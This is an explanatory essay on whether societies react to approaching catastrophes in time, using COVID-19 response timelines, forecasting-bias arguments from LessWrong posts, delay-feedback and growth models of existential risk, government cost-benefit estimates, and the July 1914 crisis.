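# Do societies pull back from disaster or sleepwalk into it?

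## What the two views claim

People who study large-scale risks disagree about how groups, governments and publics behave as a catastrophe approaches. Some think societies react to danger strongly and dependably, and so avert the worst outcomes. Others think societies ignore, tolerate or forget dangers until it is too late to do much about them. Anyone who estimates the chance of a nuclear war, a pandemic or an accident with a powerful new technology has to guess what people will do once they see it coming, and so takes a side, knowingly or not.

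Early 2020 gave evidence for both views within about eight weeks. On 30 January the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency, but little happened for most of the following month. An international review panel later called February 2020 "a lost month" and asked why the declaration had not led to more action, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the United Kingdom's public inquiry into the pandemic, used the same phrase in her *Module 2 Report* statement (2025) about the country's four governments, which knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. Then the restrictions came almost all at once. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020)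 tracked five kinds of measure, including school closures and bans on public events, across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Four of the five reached about 80% of the member countries within two weeks in March, although those countries differed widely in their hospitals, the age of their populations and how far the virus had spread.

People can cite February as evidence that societies sleepwalk into disaster and March as evidence that they pull back, even though the same leaders were in office in both months. Each view needs to be stated more exactly than it usually is before the evidence can support either one.

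### Where the names come from

*Stabilising drag* is the claimed tendency of societies to push back harder against a danger as it comes closer. *Sleepwalking* means moving into a foreseeable disaster without acting in time, whether from inattention, habit, short-term interest or failure to agree. The term covers a society that sees the danger but spends the available time arguing over who should pay, though not one struck by something nobody could have anticipated.

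Much of the vocabulary comes from two posts on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and large-scale risk. Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) coined the term *sleepwalk bias* for forecasters' habit of underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster. Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) described the *Morituri Nolumus Mori effect*, or MNM effect, in which people's short-term reaction to danger is stronger than expected but fades once the threat is no longer imminent. ("X-risks" are existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.) Martin took the mock Latin phrase from a Discworld novel. It means roughly "we who are about to die don't want to." Schubert pointed out the resemblance between the two ideas under Martin's post, and Martin agreed that they had identified the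 same phenomenon independently.

The two terms overlap but do not mean the same thing. One of Schubert's examples is the Y2K problem, the computer faults that many people expected at the start of 2000 and that programmers largely fixed in advance. If forecasters failed to allow for such work, that is evidence of sleepwalk bias. The work is not an example of the MNM effect, which concerns late reactions to an imminent threat. In discussing that effect, Martin also observes that advance planning in 2020 was as weak as pessimists had expected.

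### Claims about the world and claims about forecasts

Sleepwalk bias is a mistake that forecasters make, and we can't infer from it how often societies avert disaster. Suppose that societies avert forty out of a hundred foreseeable disasters, and forecasters had expected them to avert twenty. The forecasters have shown sleepwalk bias, but societies have still failed to avert sixty disasters. If societies instead avert ninety and forecasters had expected ninety-five, the forecasters were too optimistic, even though societies nearly always acted in time.

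One commenter offered Schubert a sweeping "law" from the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that his own claim was different. He thinks people sometimes do sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others on average seem to think. He calls this bias a *pro tanto* reason for optimism, meaning one that stronger reasons may outweigh. A person could therefore accept everything Schubert says about the bias and still be gloomier overall than the average forecaster.

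Martin's effect has the same logical form. Martin defines it "in terms of the map, not the territory", as a consistent gap between predictions and events. Martin also suspects that it is a feature of the territory, a real regularity in how people and governments behave, and doubts that it was an accident of the response to one virus. But the post's main evidence is a list of failed predictions from early 2020, by members of the LessWrong community and some government scientists. This is primarily evidence about the people who made the predictions. Once forecasters learn to expect lockdowns, the effect as Martin defines it disappears, even if governments behave exactly as before. Supporting the claim about how people and governments behave requires evidence of how often and how well societies respond across many dangers, regardless of what anyone expected.

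Measuring the forecasters' error takes care because people who speak about disasters often switch between predictions and warnings. Schubert uses "prediction" to mean what the speaker would bet on, whereas a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. A forecast that looks badly wrong afterwards may therefore have been a sound warning that other people heeded.

### Reaction, effect and preparation

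Arguments about sleepwalking also tend to treat three questions as one: whether people react at all, whether their reaction limits the harm, and whether anyone prepares.

The evidence of March 2020 suggests that people do react, at least to some dangers. Whether their reaction limits the harm depends as much on the danger as on the people. Martin illustrates this with a thought experiment about the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above one. R0 is the value of R before anyone changes their behaviour or becomes immune. Martin argues that if the coronavirus had had an R0 of 1.5 to 2, the measures that countries actually took would have suppressed it completely, even though the same countries had been sleepwalking three weeks before. If R0 had been 8, the same measures would clearly have failed.

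To bring R down to one, people must prevent a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R0. That is half of all transmission when R0 is 2, three quarters when it is 4, and seven eighths when it is 8. The same effort can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on R0, and an observer who knows only the outcome cannot tell how hard the society tried.

Preparation is action people take before they feel a danger, and reaction is action they take once they feel it. Britain's record on preparation is poor. Hallett found that none of the four governments had anticipated or planned for a possible mandatory lockdown, so officials had to work out how to impose and lift one while the epidemic grew. She also concluded that the lockdowns saved lives. Her account of the facts is surprisingly close to Martin's, since both describe a forceful reaction with little thought behind it. They differ in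 emphasis, because Martin was looking for what had gone better than feared and Hallett for what the governments could have avoided.

Preparation and reaction are also linked in practice, since a country that already has a working system for testing people and tracing their contacts can react sooner and with milder measures. Similarly, Martin treats planning as an addition to the MNM effect because, if frightened citizens already hold R near one by themselves, a little foresight may be enough to push it below one.

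### A loop that both sides can accept

The disagreement is easier to analyse in terms of *negative feedback*, a process in which a rise in some quantity sets off changes that push it back down, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. A society facing a growing danger can work in a similar way. When the danger reaches a certain level, the *trigger*, enough people notice and decide to act. Their response may be strong or weak, and it takes effect only after a delay. If it works, the danger shrinks and people eventually relax.

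Both sides can accept that such a loop exists. Those who believe in stabilising drag think that the trigger is usually low enough, the delay short enough, and the response strong and sustained enough to prevent the worst. Those who expect sleepwalking doubt at least one of these things, and often several. The two sides therefore disagree about four quantities, each of which can vary from one danger to another.

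The trigger varied a great deal even within one pandemic. Italy imposed its national lockdown on 9 March 2020, after recording 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in control of COVID-19*). India declared one on 24 March with 434 confirmed cases and no deaths. By those counts India acted about four doublings earlier in its epidemic, though the comparison is rough because confirmed cases depend on how many people each country tested, and India had had two more weeks to watch Europe. Watching others may have mattered more than the local numbers. Sebhatu and colleagues concluded that governments' choices depended strongly on what other governments had already done, and that stronger democracies were slower to act and more likely to follow nearby countries. This kind of trigger can bring in slower countries very quickly once a few have acted,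 but it doesn't help get the first ones to act.

*Response delay* is the time between a danger reaching the trigger level and the resulting action taking effect. It includes the time it takes for the danger to show up in whatever people are watching, for someone to decide, and for the measures to work. For COVID-19, Pellis and colleagues added together the average time from infection to symptoms and the average time from symptoms to hospital admission, when many countries first tested patients. The total was at least nine days everywhere except Singapore. If a government had stopped all new infections overnight, its case figures would still have risen for more than a week.

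The two camps disagree less about how long the response lasts than about other questions. Martin already concedes, in defining the reaction, that it fades as the threat does. The camps still disagree about whether it fades before the danger has passed and whether it has any useful lasting effect.

Schubert lists five circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely, and each fits a part of the loop. A catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react. It may be uncertain or hard to observe, so that no one can tell when it has passed the trigger. It may be visible but not vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns, especially for voters. Conflict or *free-riding* (leaving others to provide a protection that one benefits from anyway) may weaken the response. And the problem may prove technically harder than people first thought. Schubert, who coined the phrase "sleepwalk bias", thus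 accepts that the loop can break at any point. He guesses that forecasters fail to distinguish the cases where it is likely to break from those where it is not, and that more often than not they expect too much sleepwalking.

### The overshoot rule

How long a delay can a society afford? Suppose that a danger doubles at regular intervals of T days and that the response takes effect L days after the danger has reached the trigger level. In L days there is room for L/T doublings, so by the time the response bites, the danger has grown by a factor of

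2^(L/T).

Now suppose that some higher level counts as catastrophic. The number of doublings between the trigger and that level is log2(catastrophic level / trigger level), where log2 of a number means how many times one must double 1 to reach it. Society escapes only if the response arrives before those doublings have run out:

L < T × log2(catastrophic level / trigger level).

The table applies this to a delay of 21 days, which might be twelve days of argument and organisation plus the nine-day lag before the effect appears in case counts. The last column gives the longest a society can delay without reaching catastrophe, if catastrophe lies at 100 times the trigger level, or about 6.6 doublings away.

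| Doubling time | Growth during a 21-day delay | Longest affordable delay if catastrophe lies at 100 times the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | about 11-fold | about 40 days |
| 3 days | 128-fold | about 20 days |
| 1 day | about 2 million-fold | under 7 days |

A society that needs three weeks to respond copes comfortably with the danger that doubles every six days, responds slightly too late to the one that doubles every three, and has no chance against the last. Its people and institutions are the same in every row. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, so an ordinary-looking error about speed can do great harm.

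British officials made such an error. Until 20 March 2020, according to Pellis and colleagues, their main scientific advisory group, SAGE, worked with a doubling time of five to six days, while confirmed cases were doubling about every three. At the advisers' rate, cases would rise roughly threefold over a nine-day lag. They rose about eightfold in the nine days after the government asked people with symptoms to isolate themselves on 13 March. Officials need the doubling time to judge how soon to respond. The reproduction number, R, indicates how strong the response has to be, but it would not have exposed the mistake, because the same R can go with a fast or slow epidemic, depending on how quickly one infection leads to the next.

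The rule also shows how much time different kinds of effort gain. Noticing the danger at half the level gains one doubling time, as does doubling the load a society can bear. Pellis and colleagues observed that even the extreme step of doubling hospital capacity would have gained three days. Deciding a day sooner gains a full day, whatever the doubling time. Extra capacity can therefore add weeks when the danger grows slowly, and a government has time to deliberate, but when it grows fast, little besides early detection and quick decisions helps.

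The derivation assumes that growth continues at full speed until the response takes effect and then stops immediately, but in real cases the change is more gradual. Hallett reports an estimate that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week, which would suggest a cut of about 80%. The estimate is probably lower because the epidemic was already slowing before the lockdown of 23 March, since the government had announced stringent restrictions a week earlier. An epidemic also has no single level at which it becomes a catastrophe. Each day of delay adds to the toll, whereas a nuclear crisis has a sharp threshold, and a late response may achieve nothing.

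### Strong responses that do not stabilise

A society that responds strongly to a danger but relies on old information can keep that danger rising and falling. Donella Meadows, an analyst of complex systems, gave an example in an essay in Nonprofit Quarterly. The shower in an old London hotel took at least a minute to respond to the tap. She turned the tap, felt no change, turned it further and got scalded, then made the same mistake in the other direction. The delay caused the problem, and turning the tap harder would have made it worse.

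The simplest mathematical version is the equation

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

Here x is the distance of the danger above or below the level at which it would come to rest, and dx/dt is the speed at which that distance changes. The right-hand side is the response. It pushes against the danger with strength k, in proportion to where the danger stood τ days ago (the Greek letter tau stands for the delay). With no delay, any positive k brings the danger smoothly to rest, and a larger k does so faster. With a delay, everything depends on the product kτ, which measures how much of the original gap the response would close before news of its own effect arrived:

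- if kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the danger settles smoothly;
- if kτ lies between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the danger overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die away;
- if kτ is greater than π/2, each swing is wider than the last.

With a delay of 21 days, a response that closes 1% of the perceived gap each day brings the danger to its resting level without swings. At 5% a day there are swings that shrink, and at 10% a day they grow, even though the target is the same. The swings stop shrinking when the delay equals a quarter of a full swing, because the response is then strongest just as the danger passes through its resting level, when no response is needed. At that limit, a 21-day delay produces swings of 84 days from peak to peak.

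For a danger that doubles at regular intervals, x should count doublings rather than cases. If caution slows growth in proportion to how many doublings above the trigger the danger was τ days ago, then the distance from the resting level obeys exactly this equation. At the resting level, caution just cancels growth, which in an epidemic means R equals one. Martin suggests a control system of this kind to explain why R hovered near one in the United States in the spring of 2020. Settling is only a modest success, however, because the resting level may be very high. With a three-day doubling time and a 21-day delay, the strongest response that still lets the danger settle leaves it at about 22 times the trigger level. A weaker response leaves it higher, and a stronger one causes growing swings. In practice the swings cannot grow forever, because no government can do more than close everything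 and an epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect.

Only a shorter delay eases this trade-off. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (2023) simulated an outbreak that began with 100 exposed people and compared two ways of steering restrictions. One relied on hospital tests, with information 14 days old, and the other on rapid public testing, with information two days old. The fresher information allowed a main control setting about two and a half times as strong, and it cut total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. Meadows likewise listed the length of delays, relative to how fast the system changes, among the places to intervene in a system.

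A government in the middle of a fast epidemic therefore faces a dilemma. The delay equation gives it a reason to wait and see what the last measure did before adding another, but the overshoot rule means that waiting can be ruinous. Britain closed its pubs and restaurants on 20 March 2020 and announced a national lockdown three days later, before anyone could measure the effect of the closures. Pellis and colleagues, who advised the government at the time, argued that waiting to measure it was too dangerous with cases doubling every three days. They recommended acting while cases are still few, which leaves time to check whether a measure works before hospitals fill. To do that, a government must be willing to act on a projection while the danger it can see is still small.

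## The case that societies pull back

A government that acts on a projection of danger needs that projection to be roughly accurate. If Schubert is right about sleepwalk bias, such projections tend to be too gloomy.

### Why forecasters might expect too much sleepwalking

Schubert gives two causes for the bias. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Anyone can extend a curve of oil consumption until it passes the known reserves. To predict what will happen, a forecaster has to guess what drivers, oil companies, engineers and ministers will do as the price rises, and how they will react to one another.

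In a comment under *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Schubert quotes the social theorist Jon Elster on a similar habit. Elster borrowed a remark from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty that we tend to see other people as "younger siblings". We know that we ourselves deliberate and change our plans, but we don't readily credit others with doing the same. Another commenter admitted to almost exactly this mistake. In early 2020 this person planned to sit out the epidemic in an apartment, but expected the public to carry on much as usual until the local hospitals were filling up.

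The second cause is that people confuse warnings with predictions. Suppose a disaster has a 90% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is an 80% chance they will act. Someone can correctly warn of a 90% risk if nobody acts, while a correct prediction, which allows for the chance that people will act, would be 22% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%). Anyone who takes the warning for a prediction will wrongly conclude that the speaker was about four times too gloomy. So while Schubert's first cause is an error of judgement, the second may be only a misunderstanding between speaker and audience.

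Speakers also have a motive to predict disaster outright when they mean that it will happen only if nobody acts. Schubert points out that "there will be a disaster if no action is taken" moves few people, because everyone knows that somebody will act. An outright prediction alarms them more, and if it spurs them to prevent the disaster, it turns out to be false. Reassurance can also be self-defeating. If people hear that the risk is 22% and relax, so that the chance of action drops from 80% to 50%, the risk rises to about 48%. Schubert therefore thinks it would be dangerous to treat sleepwalk bias as a reason to do less about existential risks. He adds that people who have studied those risks for years may have already corrected for the bias, or overcorrected.

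Some of Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking keep people from noticing a danger in time, and others keep them from dealing with one they have noticed. He cites the 2008 financial crisis as a danger that was hard to observe and the First World War as one that conflict made hard to avert. Climate change illustrates two of the conditions, because voters find nearer concerns more pressing and because each country can leave the work to others. He concludes that forecasters should estimate the likely amount of sleepwalking separately for each danger.

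### Three disasters that did not arrive

Schubert illustrates the bias with Marx's prediction of revolution, predictions of resource exhaustion, and Y2K. He believes that most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked to prevent it, but he doesn't argue for this, and the three cases are quite different.

Marx expected the ruling classes to fail to prevent a violent revolution, but in Britain and Germany they took steps that made one less likely. Parliament gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, and Bismarck introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. The Russian government conceded much less, and revolution came in 1917. Marx wanted a revolution, so his forecast can't be excused as a warning meant to prevent one. Britain is therefore a fair example of a forecaster underestimating his opponents,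 but it doesn't show that reform averted a revolution. Real wages were also rising in the later nineteenth century, and there might have been no revolution even without the reforms.

Predictions of resource exhaustion are often conditional. *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report with Donella Meadows as lead author, predicted that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing trends continued unchanged. The trends have changed, and the hundred years are not over. Where shortages did threaten, much of the response came through prices. When oil gets more expensive, it becomes worth drilling in harder places and building cars that burn less, even if nobody foresees a catastrophe. This is real negative feedback, but it works only on dangers that somebody has to pay for. The warming caused by burning oil, for example, does not raise the price of oil.

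The Y2K problem was real. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 2000 would look like 1900, and programmers found and repaired many of these faults. It is less clear how much harm the faults would have done if left alone. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which did less repair work and saw few serious failures. Defenders of the effort reply that those countries depended less on old software and used products that suppliers had already fixed. Even if the defenders are right, Y2K was about as easy to prevent as a foreseeable disaster can be, and none of Schubert's five conditions applied strongly. Everyone knew the date, the repairs were tedious but well understood, and a company that neglected its own computers would suffer for it.

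Scott Adams proposes a law that humanity always avoids the slow-moving disasters it can see coming, but he needs far better examples to support it. He offers famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the American national debt, and commenters under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* found fault with the list. One pointed out that Thomas Malthus said population would outrun food only if it grew without limit, which he did not think inevitable. Another doubted that several narrow escapes from nuclear war, followed by a Soviet collapse that surprised everyone, counted as seeing a disaster and finding a way to avoid it. Adams had cited a shrinking deficit as evidence on the debt, but the debt itself was still growing. The law also has obvious counterexamples, such as the ruin of major fisheries. If Adams answered that people had not really seen those disasters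 coming, he would be saving the law only by excluding whatever contradicts it.

One commenter listed mistakes of the opposite kind, including that of investors before 2008, who trusted the monetary authorities to prevent recessions and so felt free to be reckless. If that is right, confidence that someone will prevent a disaster can make a society less likely to pull back from it.

### The failed forecasts of early 2020

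In June 2020, Martin looked for the bias in forecasts from the first weeks of the pandemic. On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson had written that people should not expect much from a government that merely copied "a few surface features of China policy". Martin interprets this to mean that most governments could not hold R well below one without measures like China's, which included welding people into their flats and forcibly isolating the infected. By May, countries including New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their first outbreaks with only some of those measures. European lockdowns reduced R to between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.4 in Wuhan. By then, Hanson was applying his argument specifically to the United States.

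According to Martin, British officials made a similar mistake. Behavioural scientists advising the government were nearly certain that the public would not obey strict measures well enough, and thought that other European countries had imposed lockdowns largely to show solidarity. Compliance was "higher than expected". London's intensive care units also stayed within capacity, although government modellers had predicted they would not.

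Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, made the most dramatic forecast, estimating on 1 March that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. By the time Martin wrote, Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%.

Martin considers another explanation for the error about deaths. The earliest data suggested that 10 to 20% of infected people in every age group would need hospital treatment. A researcher at Imperial College London later put the rate at 4.4%, and Martin then calculated 2.3% for Britain by dividing 131,412 hospital patients by an estimated 5.75 million infections. On the revised figures, even if hospitals had been entirely unable to cope, about 2% of infected people would have died, not the 20% the first figures implied.

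An overestimated death rate accounts for most of the error in Wei Dai's forecast. The range of 190 to 760 million deaths follows if half of 7.6 billion people catch the virus and 5 to 20% of them die. With the 2% death rate that better medical data supports, the toll would be 76 million even if nobody changed their behaviour, which is 60% to 90% below the forecast.

Martin replies that the hospitalisation rate cannot explain mistakes about how many people would catch the virus, which measures governments would impose, or whether the public would obey them. That is correct, and it makes the forecasts by Hanson and the British advisers better evidence than the death tolls. The point about infections is weaker now, because more than half the world eventually caught the virus. Most of them caught it after vaccines existed, so the reaction achieved more by delaying infections than by preventing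 them.

A list of failed forecasts can't show how common the failure was, and Martin also mentions people who got it right. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. An economist friend of Schubert's wrote on 9 March that most rich countries would avoid very high mortality, but only because of drastic measures. Some clever and well-informed people evidently had the bias in early March, but it does not seem to have affected everyone who forecasts for a living or as a hobby.

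Martin makes modest claims for the MNM effect. He describes it as a brake that supplies no planning and does not help when people must respond to anything beyond their immediate incentives. It also fails if people cannot see how dangerous things currently are. Daily case counts and mass media showed people the danger in 2020, but influenza spread in 1918 with so little monitoring that nobody knows exactly where or when it began. Experts can also obscure a danger. Martin thinks that in February 2020 even those who raised the alarm often did so quietly, for fear of causing panic. An epidemic may also trigger old instincts about contamination that a nuclear or other technological danger would not.

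A commenter suggested a further limit. Staying at home slowed the epidemic for everyone, but it also protected the person who did it, so self-interest was enough to make people react. People may not react this way when protecting others doesn't also protect themselves.

### What survival is worth

In a pre-pandemic interview that Martin quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill appeals more directly to self-interest. He argues that even if Americans cared nothing for foreigners or future generations, the United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. He thinks the risk is relatively low partly because, for it to be high, people would have to be making such irrational decisions that "something's gone wildly wrong".

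American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. They use evidence such as the extra pay people earn for dangerous work to estimate the *value of a statistical life*, the total amount a large group would pay for a change that saves one of them on average. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million. Reducing the risk of death by one percentage point for 300 million people would save three million lives on average. At that price, the reduction is worth about $35 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year.

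That sum is too high, because it comes to $118,000 per person, which most people could not pay. Studies of this kind usually concern much smaller risks, often around one in 10,000, for which the same rate gives a more affordable $1,180. But the conclusion would hold despite a large error, because a tenth of the sum would still be $3.5 trillion.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Schubert's economist friend said that economists often make the opposite mistake to sleepwalk bias, since the people in many of their models take full account of the future. Such models show what societies would do about catastrophic risk if they reasoned as MacAskill expects.

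In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) examines how the theory of economic growth changes when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. A third car adds less to someone's life than the first, but an extra year of life lets them go on enjoying everything they have. As people grow richer, they may therefore become willing to give up more and more consumption for safety.

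Economists commonly write the wellbeing that a person gets from a year's consumption, c, as

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The constant b reflects the value of being alive at all. γ (gamma) measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as a person consumes more, and when it equals 1, a logarithm replaces the second term. The value of a year of life, measured in goods, is u(c) divided by the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption would add. The table expresses this value in years of consumption at the person's current standard of living and assumes that it starts at four years.

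| Consumption compared with today | Value of a year of life if γ = 0.5 | If γ = 1 | If γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 times | 3.4 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 4 times | 3.0 | 5.4 | 19 |
| 8 times | 2.7 | 6.1 | 39 |

If γ is 2, a person who becomes eight times richer goes from valuing a year of life at four years' consumption to valuing it at 39 years' consumption at the new, much higher level. If γ is 0.5, growing richer makes safety relatively less attractive. Jones finds that under standard preferences the value of life may rise faster than consumption, in which case society should accept slower growth than it could achieve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and judges it consistent with the data, including a rise in health spending that higher prices only partly explain.

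Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extend the reasoning to existential catastrophe. They imagine a single planner who sets policy for the whole of civilisation. Technology, A, fixes the most that people could consume, and it grows at a steady rate. The planner chooses what fraction of that maximum, x, they will actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky methods of production or paying for such things as pandemic detection. The chance of catastrophe per year is

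δ = k · A^α · x^β,

where k is a constant. Better technology raises the danger, and cutting x lowers it. The authors assume that β is greater than both α and 1, which means that restraint can more than make up for the risks of new technology.

The planner should go on buying safety until the next bit of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it would buy. With the measure of wellbeing above, the two balance when

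δ = c^(1−γ)/(β·V),

where V is the value that the planner puts on civilisation's whole future. A poor society starts out below this level of risk even when it consumes everything it can, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the danger grows with technology. But if γ is greater than 1, the level of risk worth tolerating falls as consumption rises. Eventually the actual risk meets it, and from then on the planner spends enough to bring the danger down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

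For illustration, let α be 1 and β and γ both be 2, and treat V as constant. Once the planner has begun to buy safety, each eightfold improvement in technology doubles consumption and halves the yearly risk. After the first such improvement, technology would have allowed eight times the consumption, so people are giving up three quarters of what they could have had. If technology improves by 2% a year, an eightfold improvement takes about a century. If the risk peaks at 0.1% a year, the yearly risks from then on add up to about 0.15, however long civilisation lasts, so the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is e^(−0.15), or about 86%. If the risk instead stayed at 0.1% a year for ever, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

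Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly study whether faster technological progress is dangerous. They argue that it usually lowers total risk, because society spends less time in the dangerous period and becomes rich enough to buy safety sooner. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

### What the models need

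For these results to hold, people must want safety, recognise the danger in time and be able to buy enough protection. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less. The 2024 version makes exceptions for sufficiently extreme policy failures and for risks that come from the speed of development itself.

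Critics have found the assumption of a single planner hardest to accept. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that consumption is not the key question when states are rivals. A government that fears conquest may spend heavily on weapons and dangerous technology however rich its citizens are. Wealth might make rival states keener to survive, but each may see the dangerous technology as the way to do so. Another commenter worried more about competition between states, which could change the results altogether, than about societies spending somewhat too little on safety.

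The planner must also keep valuing the future as the danger grows. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to believe in a risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Parents facing their own deaths can take comfort in the hope that their children will outlive them, but extinction would kill their children too. If the population is constant and people have no other reason for impatience, they value next year's wellbeing at 1 − M times this year's, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. A benefit fifty years away then keeps 95% of its weight if M is 0.1%, but only about 60% if M is 1%.

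The planner's model has the same mechanism, because a future that may never arrive has a lower V, and a lower V justifies less spending on safety. But a large risk is usually cheaper to reduce by a given amount than a small one, which justifies more spending. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will work, because those people can support the measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Their argument therefore applies best to people who accept that a danger is real but see nothing that would reduce it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the same two economists accept that risk would eventually fall along the Kuznets curve unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it.

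### What governments actually spend

Shulman and Thornley apply MacAskill's kind of reasoning to American policy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Drawing mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The estimates are largely matters of judgement, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

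They then assess a package of precautions, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, as the most demanding official rule requires, leaves $646 billion. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

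Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending" on preventing catastrophes, even if the government considers only Americans alive today. The weak point is their assumption that their package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which they defend as a low bar but do not measure. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by at least about 0.06 points. Their case on pandemics needs less guesswork. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad have come about once a century. Making such a pandemic a fifth less likely in any given year would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

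MacAskill reasons that survival is worth trillions, so people will probably pay for it. Shulman and Thornley start from much the same valuation but find that the government is not paying even when the price is comparatively low. Their finding is largely consistent with Martin's view, which expected governments to prepare badly and react strongly, but it is a serious problem for MacAskill's inference and for models in which a planner buys protection long before anything goes wrong.

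A defender of the models could answer that spending only has to rise as societies grow richer, even if it is always too low. Suppose the government in the numerical example values the future a tenth as much as the planner does. It could easily do so by counting only its own citizens, since fewer than 4% of the lives saved by Shulman and Thornley's package would be American. This government would start spending on safety about 58 years later than the planner, when the yearly risk is three times as high. The risk would then fall, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether would be about 56%, compared with 86% under the planner.

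## The case that societies drift into disaster

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model always knows how large the danger is and wants to reduce it. People who expect societies to sleepwalk into disaster point to cases where leaders had a lot to lose, had heard the warnings, and went ahead anyway. The best-known case is the outbreak of the First World War, which Christopher Clark described in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012).

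### July 1914

In Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, the Bosnian Serb Gavrilo Princip shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Thirty-seven days later, five of Europe's great powers were at war. For most of that time, only the governments in Vienna and Berlin were making decisions that mattered, according to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *July Crisis 1914*.

Vienna suspected Serbia of arranging the murder but had little evidence. The chief of the general staff wanted to mobilise the next day. The foreign minister, Count Berchtold, first wanted to know what Germany would do. On 5 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Germany's full support, even if Russia, Serbia's protector, joined the war. Historians call this the "blank cheque". Two days later, Berchtold told his fellow ministers that a war with Serbia could lead to one with Russia. All except the Hungarian prime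 minister agreed to send Serbia demands it would almost certainly refuse.

Austria-Hungary's leaders settled the text of their ultimatum to Serbia on 14 July 1914 but waited until 23 July to deliver it. Soldiers were on leave to bring in the harvest, and the French president was about to visit Russia. The leaders wanted him to be sailing home when the ultimatum arrived, so that the French and Russians couldn't discuss the demands in person.

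Serbia had 48 hours to answer. On paper it accepted most of the demands, and even Wilhelm now saw no reason for war. Austria-Hungary nevertheless declared war on Serbia on 28 July and shelled Belgrade the next day. Russia had begun military preparations on 26 July and ordered full mobilisation on the 30th. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August on its way to attack France. Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

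The governments that wanted to prevent war had five days between the ultimatum and the first declaration of war. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, repeatedly proposed a conference, but Berlin gave the idea only half-hearted support and Vienna did not take it up. Vienna and Berlin had hidden their plans for most of July, which left the other governments very little time to react.

### Did the leaders know what they were doing?

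By the 1980s, most historians agreed that Germany was most responsible. Clark refused to rank the guilty and paid more attention to Serbia, Russia and France. Despite his title, he describes leaders who approached danger "in watchful, calculated steps" but were "blind to the reality of the horror" they were about to cause (both quoted in HistoryNet).

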